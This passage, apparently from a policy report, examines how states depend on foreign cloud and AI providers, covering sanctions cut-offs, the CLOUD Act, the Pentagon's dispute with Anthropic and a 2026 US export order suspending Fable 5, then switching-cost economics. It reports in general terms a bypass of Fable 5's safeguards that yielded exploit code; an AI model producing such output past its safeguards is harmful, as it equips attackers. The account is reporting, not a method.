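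The sanctions also reached judges. In May 2026, representatives of Microsoft, Google and Amazon testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, asked whether Nicolas Guillou, a sanctioned ICC judge, could open a personal Gmail account. Google's representative confirmed that Guillou could not. Amazon's representative said he couldn't answer because his division's customers were mainly businesses.

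Farrell and Newman wrote in 2019 that the United States had no institution for cutting whole countries off from the internet, but sanctions law turned out to be enough to cut off named individuals.

### The Indian refiner

Microsoft stopped serving the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy after the European Union included the company in its July 2025 sanctions against Russia. The EU did so mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of Nayara, WorldECR (2025) reports. Nayara's staff lost Outlook and Teams, and the company complained that it could not reach its own data and tools although it had paid for the licences in full, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Nayara owns about 8 per cent of India's oil-refining capacity and 7 per cent of its filling stations, according to S&P Global.

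Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law required the cut-off, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. It blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the European rules, sued in the Delhi High Court for breach of contract, and hired the Indian company Rediff as a stopgap. Rediff (2025), which also runs a news site, reported that Microsoft restored everything at ten o'clock on Wednesday 30 July, before the hearing. The outage lasted about two days, based on the reported dates. It may have been longer, because those dates would mean that Nayara lost its email, sued and got its case before a judge all on one Monday.

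The court recorded that Nayara's immediate complaint was resolved, told Microsoft to address any further complaints and left Nayara free to return to court. It did not decide whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut off Nayara's services. Nayara called the outcome a decision in its favour. Microsoft said it was committed to its customers in India and was in talks with the European side, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

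Sanctions, rather than the loss of Microsoft services, damaged India's fuel supply. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes Nayara's production cuts to a shortage of storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The sanctions caused both problems, and restoring Outlook did not solve them.

The Nayara case suggests that a provider's home state is not the only state with power over it. Microsoft is American, but it does so much business in the European Union that European sanctions could interrupt an Indian refiner's email. India is also a large market, and Microsoft restored service within days of an Indian lawsuit, though the timing does not prove that the lawsuit was the reason. Small dependent states don't have markets large enough to give them similar leverage.

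### The Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review, hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it, and said its standard terms of service prohibited such use. On 25 September the company disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services. Smith wrote to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft was a company and not a government, and that like any company it decided what to offer its customers.

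Microsoft had promised its customers that it would not look at their content in an investigation of this kind, so the reviewers worked from the company's own financial records, internal documents and messages. These supported parts of The Guardian's story. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources knew things that Microsoft could not find out without breaking that promise. Employees had also been protesting, and about a dozen had been fired or arrested, according to The New Arab. Microsoft could thus switch off a service without knowing in detail how the customer was using it, and it acted under pressure from reporters and its own staff.

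No government ordered this cut-off, and Smith gave no end date. It is better evidence than the other two cases that the companies hold the power, because Microsoft wrote the rule, decided that it had been broken, and imposed the penalty on the armed forces of a close American ally.

The unit seems to have lost little, however. It appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands, where Microsoft had been storing them, within days of the first article and more than a month before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to the extract from The Guardian published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon and the Israeli military did not comment. A customer with several weeks' warning and another supplier can move its data before it is cut off. A campaigner quoted by TechYes complained that most of Microsoft's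 contract with the military was still in force, and Smith told employees that the company's cyber security work for Israel would continue.

### What an American court can demand

Even a customer that keeps its service can lose the secrecy of its data. The American law that worries European governments most is the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018. *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques* (Richard, 2025), a report for the French Senate's law committee, describes the procedure. An American investigator who wants the content of someone's files must show a judge probable cause to think that they contain evidence of a crime under American jurisdiction. If the judge issues a warrant, the investigator serves it on the cloud company, which must hand over any of those files in its possession, custody or control, wherever they are stored.

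The US law applies to data a company controls, so it can cover files in a Marseille data centre if the company that runs the centre answers to an American parent. It also covers some foreign companies with American customers.

A second law, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), allows American intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without an individual warrant. This is probably the greater danger for a ministry, because its files will seldom be evidence of an American crime but may well interest a foreign intelligence service. A comparable Chinese law from 2017 obliges citizens and companies to support the country's intelligence services.

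European law pushes the other way. Under the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. A cloud company can therefore receive an American order that European law does not recognise. Latombe (2026), in the National Assembly's report on the same bill, recounts how the EU's highest court twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020. A third arrangement is still in force. (Latombe himself brought a case against it, and lost in September 2025.)

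On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, about data that public bodies entrust to Microsoft through UGAP. UGAP is the state's central purchasing agency, and it serves schools and town halls, among others. The senators asked whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass on this data in response to an American order without the French authorities' consent. "No, I can't guarantee that, but again, this has never happened," he replied, in the translation given by BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*. According to ActuIA, he and a colleague had explained that Microsoft would contest an order it thought unfounded, but would hand over the data if compelled.

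Carniaux was describing a legal duty that Amazon and Google also have. Newspapers treated his answer as a confession, but a lawyer for an American company could hardly have answered differently.

### What the companies reply

The companies mainly reply that such demands almost never succeed. At the 2026 hearing, Corine de Bilbao, the head of Microsoft France, testified that Microsoft had never disclosed a European public body's data to the American authorities, and had disclosed a private company's data in one case in three years. Microsoft's contracts promise to challenge every demand in court, whether under the CLOUD Act or FISA. Amazon's representative said it had never given the American government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States in response to a demand, including secret ones.

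These are counts of disclosures, which do not give a success rate without the number of demands. Latombe asked how a company could give an exact count when some demands are secret, and remarked that if the answers were right, the two laws served no purpose. Google's representative said American law allowed the company to publish only broad ranges for FISA demands, such as 0 to 500, and that its French staff knew nothing more precise.

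The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether the companies would be legally obliged to hand over the data once the last appeal had failed. De Bilbao described the legal and technical obstacles and offered to reply in writing. Amazon's representative said the situation had never arisen. Google's said his company complied with judges wherever it operated. Chatelain took all three answers to mean that the companies would have to hand over the data.

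The companies' second reply is that they cannot disclose data they cannot read. If a customer encrypts its files and keeps the only key, a cloud company served with a warrant can provide only the encrypted files. Microsoft's technology director said that the company encrypts all customer data, but most of the protection depends on who holds the key. When asked, neither he nor his counterpart at Amazon knew what share of customers held their own keys. Amazon manages the keys by default, though it says that its hardware prevents its own operators from accessing customers' data. The French cyber security agency does not consider encryption enough on its own, partly because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud as well.

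Having a local company run the service limits the foreign supplier's control further. In France, the defence company Thales runs a service called S3NS on Google's software. Google holds about 5 per cent of the venture and has a non-voting observer's seat. Google places updates on a quarantined server, and Thales decides whether to install them. Google cannot enter the system, so an American warrant served on Google should not yield any data from it. S3NS took five years to obtain the French government's strictest security qualification, which it received in December 2025. Microsoft's equivalent, which Orange and Capgemini own, had still not received it in May 2026. Richard estimates that qualified services cost 25 to 40 per cent more than the same supplier's ordinary ones.

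A local operator also gives some protection against being cut off, but it still needs the foreign provider's updates. Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for twelve months if the updates stop. Opinions differ on how safe it would be during those months. Microsoft's technology director thought that a cloud without updates would take several six-month periods to become seriously risky. Chatelain cited an estimate from the French security agency that attackers exploit a new flaw after five days on average, and said that other specialists had told the inquiry it takes one day.

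Amazon, by contrast, has kept ownership of its European cloud, which opened in January 2026 with European staff and its own copy of the source code. It promises twelve months' notice before ending the service. Latombe asked for documents that would dispel any suspicion of "souverain-washing", and asked whether the contracts allowed for the service to be nationalised if the US government ordered Amazon to stop providing it.

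De Bilbao called the probability of a general shutdown extremely low or even nil, and said it would be suicidal for a company with Microsoft's investments in Europe. That is a good argument about Europe as a whole, but it doesn't apply to Khan or Nayara, whose business Microsoft could easily afford to lose. When Latombe brought up the Indian case, de Bilbao said it was outside her area.

### How far the cases apply to AI models

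The provider of a closed AI model can cut off a customer remotely in almost the same way as a cloud or software company, with no new technical step. Officials reach the model through an account, just as Khan reached his mailbox. Many ministries buy their models from the same cloud companies, and in the Israeli case the provider disabled AI services along with the storage.

The provider's home government has legal authority over AI models too, but its rules for them are harder to foresee. The sanctions on the ICC named people, and the European sanctions named Nayara, so customers could at least check whether they were listed. Smith described Washington's approach to AI as "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (quoted in the headline of Nolan (2026), *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*). Microsoft cannot warn customers about a rule if it cannot tell which of them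 the rule will affect.

All three cut-offs also had narrow targets: one person, one company and some of one ministry's subscriptions. They don't show what would happen if an entire administration lost a service at once, or whether the provider's home state would accept the diplomatic consequences.

Losing a cloud service is usually worse than losing an AI model, because the service also stores the customer's data. Nayara was locked out of its own records. A ministry that lost access to a model would normally still have its files, unless it also kept documents or its officials' chat histories on the provider's platform.

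The same difference limits what the CLOUD Act can obtain, since a provider that deletes each request after answering it has little to hand over. Contracts like Japan's, which forbid training on officials' inputs, do not necessarily require deletion, so a ministry would have to ask for that separately. The ministry also cannot simply encrypt everything and keep the key, as it could with an archive.

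Email software and AI models age differently. Email changes slowly, so a three-year-old mail server is still useful if someone keeps patching it, but it becomes dangerous without patches. A model's weights don't need patches, although the software around them does. The weights only fall behind newer models. Twelve months of guaranteed service would give a ministry time to move its archives, but would be less useful to a cyber defence team stuck with an ageing model.

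The customers in these cases also found replacements quickly. Khan moved to a Swiss company, Nayara to an Indian one and the Israeli unit, reportedly, to Amazon. A ministry would have a similar choice of models for routine drafting, but if it needed a frontier model, a single US government order could cover the replacement as well as the original.

Having many models to choose from on a single platform protects a customer less than it seems to. De Bilbao told the French inquiry that Azure lists more than 11,000 models, including some from the French company Mistral. A ministry that keeps three of them ready can switch if one is withdrawn, but it loses access to all three if Microsoft suspends its account.

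## How the United States restricted access to AI models in 2026

In 2025 a handful of customers lost access to their email, office software or storage because of sanctions and terms of service. The American government began deciding who could use particular AI models in 2026, starting with its own armed forces.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Anthropic's Claude in its information systems under terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the history of the dispute from a later court opinion. In January the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days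 to accept such a clause, and Anthropic refused two days later. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, which let the department exclude it from its own systems and from work that contractors did for the department. On 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The memorandum behind the decision, by Under Secretary Emil Michael, cited the refusal, Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights", and an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the executive's questioning was a misunderstanding, but Michael took it as a sign that the company might one day disable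 its software.

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under the narrower law and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That ruling allows the Pentagon to continue removing Claude.

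Anthropic had told the appeals court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the company didn't need one, because each new version of Claude behaves as Anthropic has trained it to and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions "trapped in amber". He added that the company's motives made no difference under the statute.

The same reasoning applies to any government that uses a closed model, but the Pentagon could turn to other domestic companies. A dependent state that expelled one American provider for this reason would probably replace it with another.

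Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had meant to stop sabotage and deception, and that openly enforcing a contract's restrictions was neither. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

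While the ruling stands, an American provider has a strong reason not to refuse the US government. This is a problem for foreign governments that count on a provider to take their side. The deals Leicht proposed, for example, depend on the provider lobbying for an exemption.

### From selective release to worldwide shutdown

Anthropic restricted its most dangerous model before any government told it to. In April it gave only a limited group of companies and institutions access to Mythos, because it considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities for wider release. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by early June through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing. The five firms it names, Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, are all American, though the programme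 also had foreign partners. A private company was therefore deciding which institutions around the world could use the best available tool to defend themselves.

Trump was meanwhile due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but rejected it a few hours before the signing, reportedly because David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had raised concerns. On 2 June he signed a scaled-back version with a 30-day window for voluntary review (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). It gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a framework through which developers could consult the government before releasing a model (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cyber security agency were to develop classified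 tests of models' cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*).

These measures were voluntary. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two AI models.

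Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, signed by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model.

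The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models kept working. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the new models into their operations had to stop mid-task.

### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The version with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, to government-approved defenders, while the public version remained unavailable.

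On the same day, OpenAI said it would release its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners first, as the administration had asked. According to Wingrove and Metz, the government had approved the partners. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step and expected to make the model more widely available within weeks. A customer could go to court to challenge the letter Commerce had sent Anthropic, but OpenAI's foreign customers had nothing similar to challenge because the company had agreed to a request.

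The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists more commitments. The company promised to let government testers examine its most capable models and their safeguards before release, to tell officials quickly about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended nearly two years of earlier work with the government. Lutnick said the two weeks had been spent ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

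Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company says the filter wrongly blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Users everywhere received it, so a foreign ministry that writes software with Fable 5 got a slightly more restrictive tool after a negotiation it had no part in.

Fable 5's safeguards had already reduced customers' privacy. Customers who use the model must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. This gives the company more to hand over if an American court or intelligence agency demands it. A ministry that chooses the most capable model may have to accept that risk.

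Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to re-enable it there. Mythos 5 was available again to a group of American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for the other Glasswing members, including foreign ones.

### What set off the order

The government did not publish its first letter, which Anthropic says gave no details of the security concern. The government's account comes largely from Sacks, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the company and the government had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export control when it refused.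 He compared what the bypass unlocked to a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product before safety.

Anthropic agrees there was a bypass, which it says researchers at Amazon found, but disputes what it exposed. The company says the technique turned up some relatively simple vulnerabilities that several less capable models could also find. In one case Fable 5 produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also argued that no provider can make a model immune to every bypass, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would therefore halt new releases across the industry.

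Both sides have a stake in the dispute, and Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but its finding has some outside support. In his essay *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. If they were right, the shutdown kept little from attackers, who could have used another model.

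But officials did not necessarily know this on 12 June. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, and a trusted company had just reported a flaw in them. A cautious official could reasonably have wanted the model offline until somebody had assessed how serious the flaw was. That concern justifies a pause of a few days better than a pause of eighteen days.

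Some observers suspected that the order was revenge against Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says it was unclear why the government had singled out the company, and Hegseth publicly treated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel it. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is evidence against this theory, since OpenAI had no comparable feud with the Pentagon, but it isn't conclusive because officials may have wanted to look consistent by then.

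### What export control law covers

The Export Administration Regulations are the American rules for exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Exporters of a controlled item may need a licence, depending on the item, the destination and the buyer.

If a company in California shows controlled technology to a French engineer in its own office, US law treats this as an export to France. This is called a "deemed export", and it is why an export order could cut Anthropic's researchers off from their own model.

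Commerce normally imposes new export controls by publishing a rule. It can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter that requires a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, with no public comment. Just Security says that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to specific buyers, and that the letters often precede public restrictions. No earlier letter was nearly as broad as the one sent to Anthropic, which covered every foreign national in the world.

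*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the two legal grounds that Lutnick cited. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' reported abilities provide a factual basis for concern about that risk, but it found no precedent for using this concern to require licences for people in every other country as well.

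The order could rest on a claim to control the model's weights, its outputs or remote access to it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, drew this distinction three days after the shutdown. The claims affect different people, so whether the order covers an official in Lisbon who asks Fable 5 to summarise a housing file could depend on which claim it rests on.

Model weights fit export law best because they are technology that a recipient could copy and run. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, on the control list. But an official in Lisbon can use a model while its weights stay on the provider's servers, so a control on weights would not affect her. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to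 repair the safeguards.

The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some cyberattack tools are controlled. A model's answer could therefore count as an export if it helped somebody build such a tool. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but not harmless ones such as a summary of a housing file. To justify blocking all access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers. Mayer Brown adds that the letter did not identify which controlled items the models were supposed to help anyone make or use.

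Under the **remote access** claim, letting foreigners use the model at all is an export, whatever they ask it. This is the only one of the three claims that directly covers the official in Lisbon, and it has the weakest legal support. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that Commerce did not already have this power.

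Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", and more so than the Pentagon's supply chain case. The doubts were about how far it stretched and whether the facts supported a blanket ban. Rozenshtein also thought that if Washington meant to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set standards and a procedure. (Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models only days before the letter arrived, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.)

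A court may never settle these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down as beyond Commerce's powers, but Commerce lifted the controls soon afterwards, which may make the case moot. Without a ruling, a future administration could send a similar letter, and the recipient would again have to choose between obeying at once and litigating for months.

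Commerce has since published a rule limiting remote access to chips, rather than models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to foreign data centres that will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce never enforced. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, so an ally that wants to influence such rules may have to lobby several departments.

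Another part of the rule, which affects dependent states more directly, now requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Commerce Department thinks they might be diverted. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Indonesian company therefore needs a US licence to get chips for a national data centre, while Microsoft could equip one in the same city without a licence. Whether or not it reduces smuggling, the rule gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors.

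### The "kill switch" debate

Many Europeans, including Latombe, saw the June shutdown as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for their technology. Latombe had chaired the French inquiry at which Microsoft called a general shutdown extremely improbable, and he said that events had proved such assurances wrong. In France, the far-right politician Jordan Bardella called for support for the French AI company Mistral, and the far-left politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

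Christakis agreed that the dependence was real but denied that Europe was the target. According to press reports, the administration had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, which would have cut off Americans too. When Anthropic refused, officials needed a law they could apply immediately, and the only obvious candidate was export control, which by its nature treats foreigners differently from Americans.

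The government's other legal options were poor. To use emergency economic powers, the president must declare a national emergency over a threat from abroad, and those powers have an exception for informational materials that might protect a service that produces text. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to making them stop. No American agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can seek the withdrawal of a medicine. Christakis therefore reads the words "foreign national" in the order as a result of the limits of the available law, and as little evidence of whom the government wanted to stop.

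He still objected that the order kept the model from a French engineer defending a hospital network but did not apply to an American criminal. He also complained that the government gave its allies no notice and reportedly gave Anthropic a ninety-minute ultimatum. But he thought that Europeans who said they were better off without such models were giving bad advice, because European banks and hospitals needed the same tools to find weaknesses before attackers did.

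Christakis is probably right about the intention behind the order of 12 June. But his best evidence is that Americans lost the models along with everyone else, and that was true only until 26 June, when approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back while foreign members of Glasswing waited. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the original order had no exceptions for allies. None of this required hostility to Europe. Officials fixed the problem for American infrastructure first, as a dependent state should expect a foreign government to do in an emergency.

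The "kill switch" reading also confuses the power to cut someone off with the power to make them do something. No evidence has emerged that Washington demanded anything from a European government in return for access. The concessions came from Anthropic, which accepted more government testing and changed its product. The June events therefore show that the home state has leverage over its own company. They are only indirect evidence that it has leverage over dependent states, since they show that a threat to withdraw a model would be credible.

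### Who can switch a model off

The American government cut off access to Fable 5 by writing to Anthropic, whose engineers withdrew the model. The company had refused when officials asked it to do so, but it complied within hours once the Commerce Department invoked the law. In a direct conflict over access, the provider's home government was able to overrule the provider.

However, the United States could not cut off foreigners alone. Export law gave Commerce no clear power over Americans who use an American model at home, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. The order therefore hurt the United States too, which gave it a reason to settle quickly. That harm gives other countries some protection, but they may lose it if providers learn to verify nationality, because Commerce could then exclude foreigners without affecting American customers.

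A provider can already cut off a foreign ministry easily, because the ministry usually has an account in its own name that the provider can close without checking any user's nationality. An order naming one government would therefore largely avoid the difficulty that turned the June restriction into a worldwide shutdown.

The provider has more power in ordinary times. Before June, Anthropic could choose Glasswing members, set its filters and make its rules on keeping data without official approval. A provider can also shut off a model without a government order, as Microsoft did with AI services used by an Israeli military unit. But it seems unable to keep a model available abroad once its own government has forbidden it.

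Cloud hosts could also stop serving a model, but in June they mostly followed Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft customers lost access to Fable 5 because of the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, and they waited longer than Anthropic's direct customers to get it back. A customer who bought the model through all three clouds would still have lost access.

Amazon researchers wrote the report that alarmed the government. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models, invests in the company and sells competing models. Nothing in the record shows that Amazon wanted a shutdown, and as an investor it stood to lose money from one. But when a host tests the models it sells, the developer's home government can act on the results, and the foreign customers who lose access may never see them.

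China has similar legal power over its own companies. Woodward and Rogoyski write that it has its own export controls and could restrict future generations of Chinese models, which it might do if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. They describe this as a possibility, whereas the United States has already imposed such restrictions.

The Chinese government could stop a Chinese company's hosted service, much as the US government stopped Fable 5. But if ministries were already running a Chinese model they had downloaded, it could only withhold the next release.

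## How costly it is for a government to change model supplier

A ministry that needs two years to change model supplier is more vulnerable to a price rise, or to an order like the one Anthropic received in June, than one that can move in a week. Governments publish little about what such a move costs them, so most of the evidence comes from price lists, cloud computing and the eighteen days when nobody could use Fable 5.

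### The parts of the bill

If the benefits agency that drafts letters about housing allowances wanted to replace its model, its staff would first rewrite the standing instructions behind each application, which they had tuned to the old model by trial and error. They would then run real cases through the new model, using the same documents and marking scheme, and count how many letters an official had to correct. They could not tell from a good score on a public benchmark whether the model gets the housing rules right.

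The agency's security office must also approve the new service. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for the whole federal government. GSA's *Buy SI* (short for "super intelligence", the administration's current term for AI) says a cloud service must have authorisation under a federal security programme called FedRAMP, or be in the process of getting it. GSA advises agencies to build on another agency's existing approval, which makes a widely used supplier easier to adopt than a little-known one.

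The agency then has to run a tender, retrain its officials and move its stored documents, chat histories and logs. Switching pays if the gain in later years, discounted to today's money, exceeds the sum of these costs:

G/(1 + r) + G/(1 + r)² + … + G/(1 + r)ᵀ > C

Here G is the yearly gain, r the discount rate, T the number of years the agency expects to benefit, and C the total switching cost. All the figures in this table are invented.

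| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting prompts and workflows | 12 applications, 15 days each, at $800 a day | $144,000 |
| Retesting on real cases | 2,400 cases, half an hour each, at $60 an hour | $72,000 |
| Security approval | Lump sum | $250,000 |
| Retraining staff | 2,000 officials, 3 hours each, at $50 an hour | $300,000 |
| Procurement | Lump sum | $150,000 |
| Moving data and logs | Lump sum | $60,000 |
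| Total | | $976,000 |

Suppose an agency pays its current provider $2 million a year and a rival offers the same quality for $1.4 million. Over three years, at a 5 per cent discount rate, the yearly saving of $600,000 is worth about $1.634 million today. If switching costs about $976,000 upfront, the agency should switch, because it will end up about $658,000 better off.

Delay matters as much as any item in the table. If the tender and security approval take a year, the agency loses the first year's saving, and the savings from the remaining two years are worth $1.06 million. The delay costs about $571,000, nearly twice as much as retraining all the staff.

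The switching cost of $976,000 is equivalent to about $358,000 a year over three years. The rival charges $1.4 million a year, so moving would cost the agency about $1.76 million a year in total. The present provider can make the same calculation and keep the agency by cutting its price from $2 million to just under that amount. The agency then saves more than $240,000 a year without moving, as long as the provider believes it would otherwise leave, but the provider has no reason to cut its price any further.

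Switching can also protect the agency from being cut off. If the agency sees a one-in-ten chance each year of a cutoff that would cost it $3 million, a supplier without that risk is worth an extra $300,000 a year to it. Over three years, that comes to about $817,000 after discounting. This would not justify switching by itself, but it would if the new supplier were also slightly cheaper.

### Why the first year is cheap

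A supplier that expects to keep its customers has a reason to sell to them at a loss at first. *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a survey by the economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, describes companies using introductory offers and price wars to compete for the market power they will have once customers find it expensive to leave.

The simplest version of the model has two years and several identical suppliers. Serving a customer costs a supplier c a year, and changing supplier costs the customer s. In the second year a rival would serve the customer for c, so the current supplier can charge up to c + s. All the suppliers expect this profit, so they compete for it in the first year and bid the price down to c − s. If serving an agency costs $10 million a year and moving would cost the agency $4 million, the agency pays $6 million in the first year and $14 million in the second (ignoring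 interest). The total is $20 million, the same as it would have paid if moving were free.

In this version, the customer saves as much from the low first price as it is later overcharged, so it ends up no better or worse off. Farrell and Klemperer accept that this kind of competition can sometimes work as well as ordinary competition, but they conclude that lock-in more often weakens competition and favours established companies.

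Governments have particular trouble getting an early discount that makes up for the higher prices they pay once they are locked in. The minister who benefits from the low first price may have left office by the time it rises, and the two prices fall in different budgets. The agency also has to guess its future switching cost before it has built anything on the AI model. The first price can't easily go below zero, which limits the discount. If serving the agency cost $2 million a year and leaving cost it $4 million, suppliers would have to pay the agency $2 million to take their product in the first year to offset the later increase. They are more likely to offer the product and some training for free, which may be worth much less to the agency and makes it harder to leave.

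### The one-dollar offers

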